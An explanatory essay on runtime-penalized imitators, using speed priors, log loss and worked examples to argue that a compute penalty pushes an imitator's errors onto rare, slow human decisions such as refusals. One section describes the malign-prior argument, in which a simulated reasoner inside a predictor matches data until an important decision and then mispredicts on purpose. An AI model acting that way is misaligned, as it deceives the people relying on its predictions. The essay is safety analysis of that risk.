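# Runtime-Penalized Imitators and Rare, Costly Human Deliberation

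## Predicting a person under a penalty for computing time

A runtime-penalized imitator is a computer program that predicts what a particular person would do and carries out the prediction as an action, and that was chosen by a selection process that penalizes computing time. The idea comes from the theory of inductive inference, which studies how a learner should predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Writers on AI safety adopted it hoping the penalty would keep certain dangerous programs from being selected. But people make most decisions quickly and a few slowly, and the slow ones are the obvious place to save computing time. If refusals and careful moral judgments are among the slow ones, the penalty could produce an imitator that matches the person nearly everywhere but fails on the decisions people would most want it to get right.

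The demonstrator is the person whose behavior the program copies. A predictor assigns probabilities to what the demonstrator will do, such as 90% that she signs the form and 10% that she sends it back. The predictor becomes an imitator when someone connects it to a machine that uses those probabilities to act, for instance by choosing one of the two acts at random with those odds and carrying it out.

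A blog post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes a similar case. A person sits in a sealed room, thinks for a year, and then sends out a string of bits. The predictor's users ask for the bits at the start of the year and use the forecast to guide what they do. The predictor eventually receives the real bits and can learn from its mistakes, but by then the users have already acted on the forecast. The author offers this as an illustration and doubts that it is the best way to use a predictor.

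### Mixtures of programs and log loss

Ray Solomonoff's answer to the prediction problem, from the 1960s, was to consult every program at once. Take all the programs whose output begins with the data x seen so far, and give each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so that every additional bit halves the weight. In the form that *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives, the prior probability of x is the sum of those weights:

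P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ), summed over all programs whose output begins with x

The probability that the symbol a comes next is then P(xa) / P(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs continuing with a.

Suppose only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long, works through the demonstrator's reasoning in full, and prints "refuse" next. The other is 12 bits long, consists of rules of thumb, and prints "agree". Because it is two bits shorter, the first program has four times the weight of the second, so the mixture gives a refusal a probability of 4/5. Real programs for predicting people would be enormously longer, but only the difference in length matters. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives a stock-market example. If you take a weighted mixture of the forecasts of a thousand commercial software packages, and just one of them is close to the truth, you should still get rich,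 even though you don't know which one it is.

Solomonoff's mixture is an ideal that nobody can compute, because it sums over infinitely many programs and, as *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) notes, there is no general way to tell which of them will halt.

Predictors that give probabilities are usually compared by log loss, which is −log2 q bits, where q is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. If the person refuses and the predictor had given refusal a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The loss would have been 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and zero at a probability of 1. Losses on successive decisions add up because the probabilities multiply.

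Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the demonstrator settles a matter by tossing a fair coin, even a predictor that knows this loses 1 bit per toss. A predictor is therefore judged by its excess loss, which is its log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the demonstrator's true probabilities. A predictor that gave heads a probability of 1/4 would lose about 1.21 bits per toss on average, an excess of about 0.21 bits.

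### Charging for time

Solomonoff's prior weights programs by length but not by runtime, so a program of a few lines keeps its high weight even if it runs for a billion years. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the mixture therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative is one of a family now called speed priors, which are priors over programs that give less weight to long or slow ones. Schmidhuber later explained that if some machine generated the data, that machine presumably had limited time as well, so the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t should be at most proportional to 1/t.

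The definition rests on a search procedure, FAST, that works in numbered phases. In phase i it runs every program of at most i bits, and a program of length ℓ gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A program that prints x in phase i contributes 2^(−i) × 2^(−ℓ) to the prior probability of x:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × 2^(−ℓ), summed over all phases i and all programs that print x in phase i

A slow program first prints x in a late phase, where contributions are small. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out how small. A program of length ℓ that needs t steps first succeeds at about phase ℓ + log2 t, so its contribution comes to 2^(−2ℓ)/t, up to a constant factor. (It succeeds again in every later phase, but the repeats only double the total.) They then proposed a variant that charges for length once instead of twice:

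S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ)/t, summed over all programs that print x

The subscript in S_Kt refers to Levin's Kt complexity, which is the smallest value of ℓ + log2 t among the programs that print x. Taking minus log2 of a program's weight under S_Kt gives the same sum, in bits. Doubling the running time changes the sum to ℓ + log2 t + 1, so it adds one bit whether the time goes from one second to two or from one year to two.

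| Prior | Weight of a program that prints x | Cost in bits | Cost of doubling the running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's mixture | 2^(−ℓ) | ℓ | none |
| S_Fast (up to a constant factor) | 2^(−2ℓ)/t | 2ℓ + log2 t | 1 bit |
| S_Kt | 2^(−ℓ)/t | ℓ + log2 t | 1 bit |

Schmidhuber also gives a coin-tossing recipe for his prior that helps explain these penalties. A machine starts with a small allowance of steps. Whenever the allowance runs out, the machine tosses a fair coin. Heads doubles the allowance and tails ends the run. Whenever the machine needs another bit of program, it tosses a coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. The prior probability of x is the chance that the machine's output starts with x. Each doubling of the time requires one toss to land heads, which counts as one bit. Each bit of program counts as two, one for the toss that chooses it and one for the toss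 that restores the halved allowance, so length counts double in S_Fast.

In the example of the two programs, suppose that the one that works through the demonstrator's reasoning takes eight times as long to run as the one that uses rules of thumb. Eight is three doublings, so under S_Kt its time penalty is 3 bits larger, while its length is only 2 bits shorter. For the same demonstrator, the ratio of the weights therefore goes from four to one in its favor to two to one against, and the probability of a refusal drops from 4/5 to 1/3.

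S_Kt penalizes the total time t needed to compute the whole history x, with no separate penalty for any one decision. Other runtime penalties, meaning any term in a prior or training objective that counts against a predictor for the computation it uses, work differently, which affects the argument later. S_Kt also suits people better than S_Fast does. Human behavior looks at least partly random from outside, and Filan and colleagues bounded the extra loss of S_Kt on sequences that involve chance but left that question open for S_Fast.

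S_Kt penalizes a predictor's log loss as well as its length and running time. A program that prints the demonstrator's whole history must reproduce every decision, so it needs extra bits to encode whatever its forecasts miss. Filan and colleagues construct a machine that keeps this encoding short. If an efficiently computable forecasting rule gives the history a probability q, then some input of at most −log2 q + 2 bits, which is the rule's total log loss plus 2, makes the machine print that history. A rule that loses 3 bits more than its rival over the whole history therefore needs about 3 more bits of program, and its weight falls to an eighth. The total penalty for a predictor under S_Kt is roughly the length of its rule, plus its total log loss, plus log2 of its running time. A predictor that runs in a quarter of the time can lose 2 more bits over the entire history and receive the same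 penalty.

### The penalty as a defense

Schmidhuber wanted predictions that a machine could compute. The safety literature uses his idea to guard against malign hypotheses. A malign hypothesis is a program that predicts well because it contains a reasoner with aims of its own, which could later mispredict on purpose. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how one could arise, following an argument by Paul Christiano. Simple physical laws take few bits to write down, and a program that simulates a universe with such laws may come to contain intelligent beings. These beings may work out that somebody elsewhere relies on short programs for predictions. They may then make their universe's output match that person's data until an important decision comes up. Solomonoff's weights ignore running time, so the eons of simulation don't lower this program's weight. A runtime penalty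 lowers it far more than it lowers the weight of a program that models only the demonstrator.

Several writers doubt that the penalty works at all. Xu concedes that a universe with very fast reasoners might still dominate. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a hypothesis could use abstract reasoning to work out what such beings would do, without simulating them, and that such reasoning can be both compact and quick. In a review posted beneath Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy says that the attack can apply to speed priors too. The underlying danger is also unsettled. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) gives the argument some credence but keeps many reservations.

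### The argument

Suppose the defense works, and no malign hypothesis is left. The penalty still acts on every honest predictor that remains. Call a situation a hard case if predicting the demonstrator well in it takes far more computation than usual, and call a cheap rule that stands in for the costly prediction in hard cases a shortcut. The stakes of a decision are the harm that a wrong prediction does once somebody or something acts on it. The argument then runs:

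1. A penalized predictor takes a shortcut wherever the shortcut saves more penalty than it costs in log loss.
2. Shortcuts pay best in situations that are rare and costly to predict.
3. Refusals and careful moral judgments are such situations.
4. They are also the situations in which error does most harm.

Therefore the penalty pushes error onto the decisions that matter most.

Premises (1) and (2) hold or fail in the same way for any source of data, human or not. Premises (3) and (4) are about people, and the conclusion follows only if both are true of the same decisions. An imitator that took shortcuts on the demonstrator's chess problems would not be a serious concern, even if the demonstrator rarely worked on such problems and took a long time to solve them.

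Premise (4) matters because log loss ignores stakes. Losing three bits on what the demonstrator orders for lunch counts exactly as much as losing three bits on whether she reports a crime. Selection based on the total penalty in bits therefore doesn't treat the second error as worse, and if that error adds less to the total, selection will favor predictors that make it. This can happen even if no part of the program is a reasoner with its own aims.

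No published work seems to make this whole argument, though its parts appear in several works written for other purposes. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) comes closest to premises (1) and (2), with an example from physics. Perfect spheres bounce around in a cube, and during training nearly all of them collide only with close neighbors. The simplest program has one general rule for collisions between any two spheres. A speed prior favors a program that checks only nearby pairs, which is much faster and does well until the spheres start to mix, then fails completely. Hubinger also gives the counterargument that training on enough long-range mixing would produce the general rule.

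He also quotes a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. They worried that a system might answer questions the way a human would instead of reporting the truth. They hoped a penalty for computing time would discourage this, since reproducing a human's answer to even one question seems to require running the human's whole web of beliefs. This intuition about how much computation imitation takes fits premise (3), as far as it goes. But they wanted to prevent the system from imitating a human, while an imitator is meant to reproduce what its demonstrator does, so the same penalty would discourage the behavior it is trained for.

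Xu guesses that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough for a malign reasoner to care about. High-stakes decisions would then be rare, but not necessarily slow to predict. None of these authors argues that refusals and moral judgments in particular are slow to predict. The people in their examples type, answer questions or think in a sealed room, and nobody asks them to do anything they might refuse.

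Hubinger's fast program in the spheres example fails after conditions change, when collisions that were rare in training become common. The argument about people makes the stronger claim that errors concentrate on hard cases even when those cases are exactly as frequent as in training. Each mistake then adds to the log loss, so the shortcut is favored only if it reduces the time penalty by more than it increases the log loss.

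## What a shortcut saves and what it loses

Premise (1) compares the runtime penalty that a shortcut saves with the log loss that it adds. The saving can be very large, since without the shortcut the imitator may have to work through an hour of a person's reasoning to make the prediction. The added loss is small. For a decision between two options, a well-made shortcut adds at most one bit on average, no matter how important the decision is.

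### One hundred requests

The numbers in this example are invented. A demonstrator handles 1,000,000 requests at an office, and an imitator predicts what she will do with each. For 999,900 of them, a quick look is enough to predict her response. The other 100 are hard cases that all look alike at first. She thinks about each one for an hour, then refuses 10 and agrees to 90. A predictor that followed her reasoning to the end would identify the 10 she refuses. The shortcut skips the reasoning and gives each of these 100 requests a 10% probability of refusal.

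When she refuses, the shortcut loses −log2 0.1, or about 3.32 bits. When she agrees, it loses −log2 0.9, or about 0.152 bits. The total is

10 × 3.32 + 90 × 0.152 ≈ 46.9 bits

which comes to 0.469 bits per hard case and about 0.00005 bits per prediction over the full million. If her reasoning settles every case, the predictor that follows it loses nothing, so all 47 bits are excess loss. A predictor would lose about as much by giving heads a probability of 1/4 on 225 tosses of a fair coin. An engineer who watched only the average loss would have to track the fifth decimal place to notice anything.

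In return, the predictor avoids reproducing 100 hours of reasoning. How many bits that is worth depends on the form of the runtime penalty.

### Calibration and the one-bit limit

The shortcut in the example is calibrated, meaning that the probability it gives each outcome matches how often that outcome occurs among cases the predictor can't distinguish. Other rules take just as little compute. A predictor could give refusal a probability of 50% in the hard cases, or 1%, or zero. But it would lose an average of 1 bit per hard case at 50%, about 0.68 bits at 1%, and an infinite amount at zero as soon as she refused once. Among rules that use the same probability for all 100 cases, the one that uses 10% has the lowest loss. Selection by log loss therefore favors calibrated shortcuts over miscalibrated ones.

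Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, studied a student program that learns by imitating a teacher who can see things the student can't. They proved that, in general, the best student under cross-entropy (average log loss) outputs the teacher's policy averaged over all the situations that look the same to the student. In one of their examples, the teacher walks along a line straight to a goal at one end, while the student sees only a few steps ahead. Until the student gets close to an end, it steps left or right with equal probability, because the teacher goes left in half of the situations that look the same to the student and right in the other half.

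A runtime-penalized imitator has the whole request and lacks only the computing time to work out what the demonstrator will make of it. It still averages over cases it can't distinguish in that time, just as a predictor does when it lacks the information to tell them apart.

Call the average excess loss per hard case d. Let F stand for the features that a predictor can read off cheaply, R for the result of the demonstrator's reasoning, and A for what she does. Then

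d = H(A | F) − H(A | F, R)

Here H(A | F) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor can reach using only the features that are quick to compute, and H(A | F, R) is the lowest it can reach if it also has the result of the reasoning. The difference, d, is the conditional mutual information between A and R given F. It is the average number of bits that her deliberation adds to what those features show about her choice.

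For a yes-or-no decision, H(A | F) is at most 1 bit, which is the loss of a predictor that gives both answers 50%. Since H(A | F, R) can't be negative, d is also at most 1 bit. It reaches that limit only if the look-alike cases split evenly and the reasoning determines the answer in every one. A lopsided split lowers d. If the demonstrator refused only 1 of the 100 requests, d would be about 0.081 bits. Any uncertainty that remains after the reasoning also lowers d. Suppose her hour of thought rules out refusal in 80 of the cases and leaves her equally likely to refuse or not in each of the other 20. She still refuses about 10, and the shortcut still loses 0.469 bits per case, but the predictor that follows her reasoning now loses 0.2 bits per case, so d falls to 0.269 bits.

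Stakes don't enter the formula, so d would be the same for parking permits as for the sale of poisons.

Replacing log loss with another score would not remove this low ceiling. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, asked which ways of scoring predictions give a sensible measure of how much extra information helps. Their one requirement was that condensing the outcome, while keeping everything the extra information bears on, must never make that information look more useful. For outcomes with three or more possible values, only the measure that log loss gives meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. For outcomes with two values, many others do too, including the one squared error gives. Under squared error, the shortcut in the example adds 0.09 to the loss per hard case, and a calibrated yes-or-no shortcut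 can never add more than 0.25.

It does disappear when the demonstrator gives more than a yes or no answer. With 16 options to choose from, d can be as high as 4 bits. If she explains each refusal in a letter, the predictor has to predict the letter as well. Suppose each letter contains 20 bits that nobody could have predicted without following her reasoning. The 10 letters then add 200 bits to the shortcut's loss, and d goes from 0.469 to 2.469 bits. A shortcut therefore loses much less when the record shows only what the demonstrator decided than when it also shows why.

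### Acting on the odds

The 47 bits measure how well the shortcut predicts. If someone connects the shortcut to a machine that acts, the effects depend on how the machine uses the shortcut's probabilities.

A machine can sample, which means choosing each action at random according to the predicted probabilities. It then has a 10% chance of refusing each of the 100 requests. On average, it agrees to 9 of the 10 requests that the demonstrator would refuse and refuses 9 of the 90 that she would grant. If the machine instead always takes the most likely action, it agrees to all 100 requests, because agreeing has a probability of 90% each time.

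| | Refusals among the 10 requests she would refuse | Refusals among the 90 she would grant | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that follows her reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, sampling | 1 on average | 9 on average | 18 on average |
| Shortcut, likeliest action | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Taking the most likely action makes fewer errors than sampling. It agrees with the demonstrator on 99.999% of the million decisions, against 99.9982% for sampling, but it never refuses the hard cases. The sampling imitator refuses about as often as the demonstrator, but nine in ten of its refusals fall on the wrong requests, which comparing refusal rates alone would not reveal.

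Both imitators use the same predictor and so have the same log loss, which means that selecting on log loss can't favor the one that sometimes refuses over the one that never does. Log loss rules out a predictor that gives refusal a probability of zero, but an imitator can have a perfectly calibrated predictor and still never refuse.

Sampling can blur the demonstrator's judgment, and it can also leave a student worse off than if it had learned by trial and error. Weihs and colleagues give the example of a row of doors. The first is locked, and a student can learn its code by trial and error and earn 1 point for opening it. The others are unlocked. One of them hides a prize of 2 points, and opening any of the rest loses 2 points. The prize door changes from round to round. The teacher knows where the prize is and goes straight to it. The student doesn't know, so the closest it can come to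 imitating the teacher is to open an unlocked door at random. With four doors in all, it averages minus two-thirds of a point per round, when entering the code would have earned it 1 point every time. Imitation doesn't train the student to enter the code, because the teacher never does.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) has a similar puzzle, with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The imitator could first listen for the tiger, which would lose it 1 point but give it a clue that is right more often than not. The expert already knows where the tiger is and never listens, so the imitator doesn't listen either and averages −45 points before discounting for delay.

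In both puzzles, it makes sense for someone who lacks the teacher's knowledge to do something the teacher never does. At the office, an imitator that couldn't predict the result of an hour's thought might do best to stop and ask. A demonstrator who does her own thinking doesn't need to ask, so a faithful copy of her wouldn't ask either.

Log loss also doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. During training, the predictor receives the demonstrator's real decision each time, so a bad forecast on one request doesn't corrupt the record it uses to predict the next. An imitator that wrongly grants a request has to keep making decisions in the situation that results. As Weihs and colleagues note of imitation by plain prediction, a single mistake can lead to situations that never came up in training.

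### Stopping partway

A predictor could work through the first few minutes of an hour of reasoning and guess the rest. Selection then favors predictors that keep computing as long as the next stretch of computation reduces the log loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

Computation can create usable information. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, if the demonstrator's decision follows from the request and her habits of mind, and the predictor has a full description of both, her hour of thought adds no information, because a computer without limits could derive the decision from the start. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead measures information relative to a family of permitted predictors. The information that a text gives about an outcome is the amount by which the best predictor in the family can reduce its log loss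 by using the text. For example, an ordinary reader learns almost nothing about the enemy's plans from an intercepted message in cipher, but learns a great deal once somebody deciphers it, and deciphering is pure computation.

They also prove that enlarging the family of predictors never raises the lowest loss it can reach. So if d(c) is the excess loss of the best predictor that spends at most c units of computation on a hard case, d(c) can only fall or stay level as c grows. In the office example, d(c) starts at 0.469 bits and reaches zero once c covers the full hour, and how it falls in between makes a large difference.

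Suppose that following the demonstrator's reasoning takes 60 units, one for each minute, and that the penalty adds a fixed number of bits per unit, as only some penalties do. Consider two versions of her reasoning:

- **Gradual.** After 6 units the predictor can sort the 100 requests into 80 that she will certainly grant and 20 of which she will refuse half. That takes 600 units in all and reduces the loss from 46.9 bits to 20, a saving of about 0.045 bits per unit. Only the 20 doubtful requests need the remaining 54 units each. Those 1,080 units save the last 20 bits, or about 0.019 bits per unit.
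- **Sudden.** The first 59 minutes reveal nothing about the outcome, and everything turns on the last. The predictor has to spend 6,000 units to save 46.9 bits, or about 0.008 bits per unit.

| Penalty per unit | Gradual reasoning | Sudden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 bits | Follows it to the end | Follows it to the end |
| 0.01 bits | Follows it to the end | Takes the shortcut |
| 0.03 bits | Stops after 6 units | Takes the shortcut |
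| 0.05 bits | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut |

She would refuse the same 10 requests whether her reasoning is gradual or sudden, and either kind takes her an hour. At a penalty of 0.03 bits, an imitator that samples wrongly grants about 5 of those requests if her reasoning is gradual and about 9 if it is sudden. It does worst on decisions that stay unpredictable until the reasoning is nearly finished, because doing only part of the reasoning doesn't improve its predictions.

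This order depends partly on the 80 requests that drop out early. Suppose instead that the first 6 units reduced the loss to 20 bits by making every case a little clearer, without settling any of them. The predictor would then need the other 54 units in all 100 cases, and each of those units would save only about 0.0037 bits. At a penalty of 0.005 bits per unit, the winning predictor would finish the sudden reasoning but not the gradual reasoning. So the sudden cases do worst at penalties that are too high to justify the whole computation but low enough to justify part of it.

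Cryptography provides the extreme case of sudden reasoning. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the output of a strong generator looks random to every observer that lacks the seed and has only polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. No such observer can predict the next bit appreciably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist but haven't proved it. An accountant who signs only if two long columns of figures balance to the cent is in a fairly close position, since adding up half of each column hardly helps.

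Finzi and colleagues contrast this with chaotic systems, such as Lorenz's equations, in which tiny differences grow until nobody can forecast the exact state far ahead. A limited observer can still learn how often the system visits each region. Similarly, a calibrated shortcut gets the frequencies of the demonstrator's behavior right but gives no further information about the case at hand.

### The robot that does best by failing

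In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano raises a more radical worry about imperfect imitation. In his example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that is almost indistinguishable from the person's failures. Christiano argues that, for many natural meanings of "best", the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time. But the person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

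He names three such meanings. Failing every time makes it most likely that the robot and the person do the same thing. It makes the two hardest to tell apart. And it minimizes the KL divergence between their behavior, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence differs according to which distribution comes first. Write P for the person's probabilities and Q for the robot's:

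KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × log2 [P(a)/Q(a)], summed over all acts a

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) × log2 [Q(a)/P(a)], summed over all acts a

P is the person's distribution over acts, and Q is the robot's. The divergence KL(P‖Q) averages over what the person does and equals the excess log loss from predicting the person with the robot's probabilities. KL(Q‖P) averages over what the robot does. Either divergence is infinite if its first distribution gives positive probability to an act that has zero probability under the second.

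The table compares a policy that always fails with one closer to what the person wants, which fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly.

| Measure | Fails every time | Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that person and robot do the same thing | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL(Q‖P), robot relative to person | 4.3 bits | infinite |
| KL(P‖Q), excess log loss | infinite | infinite |
| How often the best judge identifies which of the two made a trial | 97.5% | 97.5% |

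Christiano's claim holds for the chance of a match. It also holds for KL(Q‖P), which is log2(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, for a robot that always fails, while any slow stacking makes it infinite. The claim about telling robot from human depends on how the judge is scored. If the judge only guesses which is which, the two robots are equally easy to detect. A judge who states probabilities gains about 0.85 bits from a trial if the robot always fails and 0.95 bits if it mostly stacks slowly, so the robot that always fails is harder to detect by that measure.

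The claim doesn't hold for log loss. The person usually stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, and every policy the robot can carry out assigns that act zero probability. They all have infinite excess log loss, so log loss gives no reason to prefer failing.

This bears on a reply by Michael Cohen, who has proposed imitation as a safe use of advanced AI. Cohen didn't see why an approximation of ideal sequence prediction would go wrong here. He wrote that such a predictor minimizes KL(P‖Q), the divergence from the human to the imitator, which is easier to think of as ordinary Bayesian updating. Each extra bit of log loss halves a program's relative weight, so weight concentrates on programs with low log loss, and hence low KL(P‖Q).

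Cohen is right that this process wouldn't single out the robot that always fails. But if the mixture contains only policies that the robot can carry out, the process doesn't single out a better one either, because the first quick success reduces every weight to zero. If the mixture also contains predictors that assign quick success its true probability of 95%, the process will single out one of those. The prediction will then be perfect, but the robot will still have to do something when the predicted act is one it can't perform.

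Christiano later listed reasons other than slow arms why a machine might fall short, such as a model that is too small, too little training data, or training that gets stuck. A runtime penalty would fit on the list, but it affects yes-or-no decisions less severely than a slow arm does. The imitator at the office can both refuse and agree, and lacks only the computation to tell when to do which. The best predictor available to it gives refusal a probability of 10%, so its log loss stays finite. The block-stacking argument therefore doesn't show that a penalized predictor will drop refusals from its forecasts.

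Christiano's own remedy, described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the human to change the demonstration, still succeeding at the task but trying to look like the machine to the judge. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. A judge learning to tell the two apart may adopt the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The machine then tries and fails to collect stars and ends up with few points, although it could have matched the human's score. With Christiano's remedy, the player stops collecting stars, and the person with the blocks learns to stack them slowly.

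The same remedy would work less well at the office. The demonstrator would have to decide the hard cases in a way that a predictor that uses little compute can follow, perhaps with a short checklist. The predictor would then imitate her accurately, but she would no longer spend the hour of thought that made her refusals worth copying.

### When training uses the other direction

Behavioral cloning, which trains a model to predict an expert's acts, minimizes KL(P‖Q), as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains. Other training methods use KL(Q‖P), the direction in which Christiano's argument does hold. In one such method, common for language models, developers take a model that has learned to imitate text and train it further by rewarding good results. To limit the change, they penalize the KL divergence of the new policy relative to the old one,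 as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes.

Suppose the old policy is the calibrated shortcut from the office, which refuses 10% of the hard cases, and the new policy never refuses. The divergence from old to new, which is the direction of log loss, is infinite. The divergence from new to old, which the developers use, is log2(1/0.9), or about 0.152 bits per hard case. For a policy that always refused, this second divergence would be 3.32 bits. A penalty based on it therefore does little to stop a modest reward for agreeing from eliminating most of the refusals.

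The two directions of KL divergence heavily penalize opposite errors. Log loss is infinite if a predictor rules out something the demonstrator sometimes does, but it rises only slightly if the predictor gives a small probability to something she never does. Giving such an act a probability of 1% adds about 0.0145 bits per decision. KL(Q‖P) is infinite for that same 1%, but it stays small if the predictor rules out acts she rarely does.

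Some researchers prefer KL(Q‖P) for safety. Experts often have several distinct ways of doing a task, which statisticians call modes. According to *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), behavioral cloning interpolates between the modes, while minimizing KL(Q‖P) settles on a subset of them. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) says that averaging over modes can be dangerous and favors KL(Q‖P), which may lose some of the expert's variety but avoids behavior that differs greatly from the demonstrations. That preference makes sense for a driver who passes a tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, because either side is safe and the average of the two hits the tree. It makes much less sense for the demonstrator at the office. She refuses less often than she agrees, so an imitator that settled on her larger mode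 would agree to every hard request.

Cohen still defends imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), he and Hutter argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a program that did would be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one. Their argument covers acts that nobody would mistake for the demonstrator's. A wrongly granted request is harder to catch, because the demonstrator grants nine in ten of the requests that look just like it. Somebody would have to redo her hour of reasoning to spot the error.

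## When rarity makes a decision more likely to be skipped

According to premise (2), shortcuts are most useful in situations that are both rare and take a lot of computation to predict. The part about computation is easy to accept, since a shortcut that replaces an hour of computing saves more than one that replaces a minute. Rarity is harder to judge because it shrinks both the saving and the loss. If hard cases become ten times rarer, skipping them saves a tenth as much computation but also loses a tenth as many bits. So whether rare cases are more likely to be skipped than common ones depends on how the runtime penalty converts computation into bits.

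Penalties differ in what they measure. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger divides speed priors into two families. One combines a program's length with the number of steps it takes, either the maximum on any input or the average over some distribution of inputs. The other treats the predictor as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, and counts either all the gates (circuit size) or only those along the longest path from input to output (circuit depth). *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists similar terms that developers could add to a training loss: the total size of the network, the average number of computations per task, or an estimate of the depth.

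At the office, an ordinary request takes c = 1 second of computing, and following the demonstrator's reasoning in a hard case takes C = 3,600 seconds. Hard cases make up a share e = 0.0001 of all requests, and the shortcut loses d = 0.469 bits on each of them. The formulas and figures that follow are original calculations for this invented office, except those attributed to a named author.

### The logarithm of total time

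S_Kt adds log2 of the time needed to produce the whole history. A predictor that takes the shortcut spends 1,000,000 seconds on the million requests. A predictor that follows the reasoning spends another 3,599 seconds on each of the 100 hard cases, which multiplies the total by

1 + e(C − 1) = 1.3599

The extra computing therefore raises the penalty by log2 1.3599, or about 0.44 bits, for the entire history. The shortcut loses 0.469 bits on each hard case, so a single hard case outweighs that increase, and the other 99 add to the shortcut's disadvantage.

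Deliberation adds so little to the runtime penalty because the penalty grows with the logarithm of total time, and the routine work has already taken so long. After a million seconds, one more hour adds about 0.005 bits, roughly a ninetieth of the number it saves. The same hour would have added about 5.2 bits if the hard case had been one of the first hundred requests.

Much slower reasoning doesn't change the result much. If each hard case takes 1,000,000 seconds, or eleven and a half days, the total time is 101 times as large. That adds 6.7 bits to the penalty, which 15 hard cases are enough to offset. Even if every request were that hard, the penalty would rise by only 20 bits over the whole history.

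These figures depend somewhat on the machine. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that an algorithm's running time can change with the kind of machine that runs it. Filan and colleagues allow the machine that defines S_Kt to simulate other machines with a polynomial slowdown. If that slowdown squared every running time, the 0.44 bits would become 0.89, and offsetting them would take two hard cases instead of one.

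The length of the program matters far more. A predictor that can follow the demonstrator's reasoning presumably needs instructions that the shortcut doesn't. If the extra length is Δℓ bits and the history contains m hard cases, deliberation wins when

m × d > Δℓ + log2(1 + e(C − 1))

In the example, m × d is 46.9 bits, so deliberation is favored only if its program is at most 46 bits longer than the shortcut's, which is less than six characters of text. If it is 1,000 bits longer, it needs 2,134 hard cases, and the demonstrator takes more than 21 million requests to meet that many. Solomonoff's mixture, which has no runtime penalty, would need 2,133. Under S_Kt, then, an office like this one would probably get the shortcut at first, and the runtime penalty would have almost no effect on that.

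Rarity still matters here, but only by causing a delay. If hard cases come up half as often, they take twice as long to make up for the extra program length, but with enough data they always do.

This conclusion is consistent with a result by Filan and colleagues. They prove that if some program prints an endless sequence within a certain time, programs whose running time grows faster than that contribute a vanishing share of S_Kt's weight as the sequence gets longer. Deliberation isn't slow in this sense, because it multiplies the running time by a fixed 1.36, so its time grows no faster than the shortcut's. The shortcut also can't print the demonstrator's decisions without stored corrections, which keep getting longer.

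### A fixed price per second

A developer who trains a neural network is more likely to put a fixed price on computation. Each prediction then adds its log loss plus k bits for every second spent on it. Averaged over all requests, deliberation adds k × e(C − 1) bits and saves e × d. The frequency e appears on both sides and cancels, so selection drops deliberation when

k(C − 1) > d

In the office example, the break-even value of k is 0.469/3,599, or about 0.00013 bits per second. If k is 0.0001, the penalty for following the hour of reasoning is 0.36 bits, and the predictor keeps following it. If k is 0.0002, the penalty is 0.72 bits, and the predictor uses the shortcut instead. The result is the same whether hard cases make up one request in ten or one in a billion.

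More data doesn't help either. Doubling the history doubles both the computing time and the losses, so a shortcut that scores better after a million requests still scores better after a trillion. Deliberation therefore fares worse than under S_Kt, but only because of the computation it takes. Under this penalty, the half of premise (2) about computation holds and the half about rarity fails.

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks this way. The networks could repeat their computation any number of times before answering, and the training loss added a fixed penalty for each repetition. In one test, a network received 64 numbers, each of them 1, −1 or 0, and had to decide whether the number of ones was odd. This is a clear case of sudden reasoning, because overlooking a single number can reverse the answer. Networks that couldn't repeat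 their computation were wrong almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Networks that could repeat it had an average error below 5% when the penalty was 0.03 or less.

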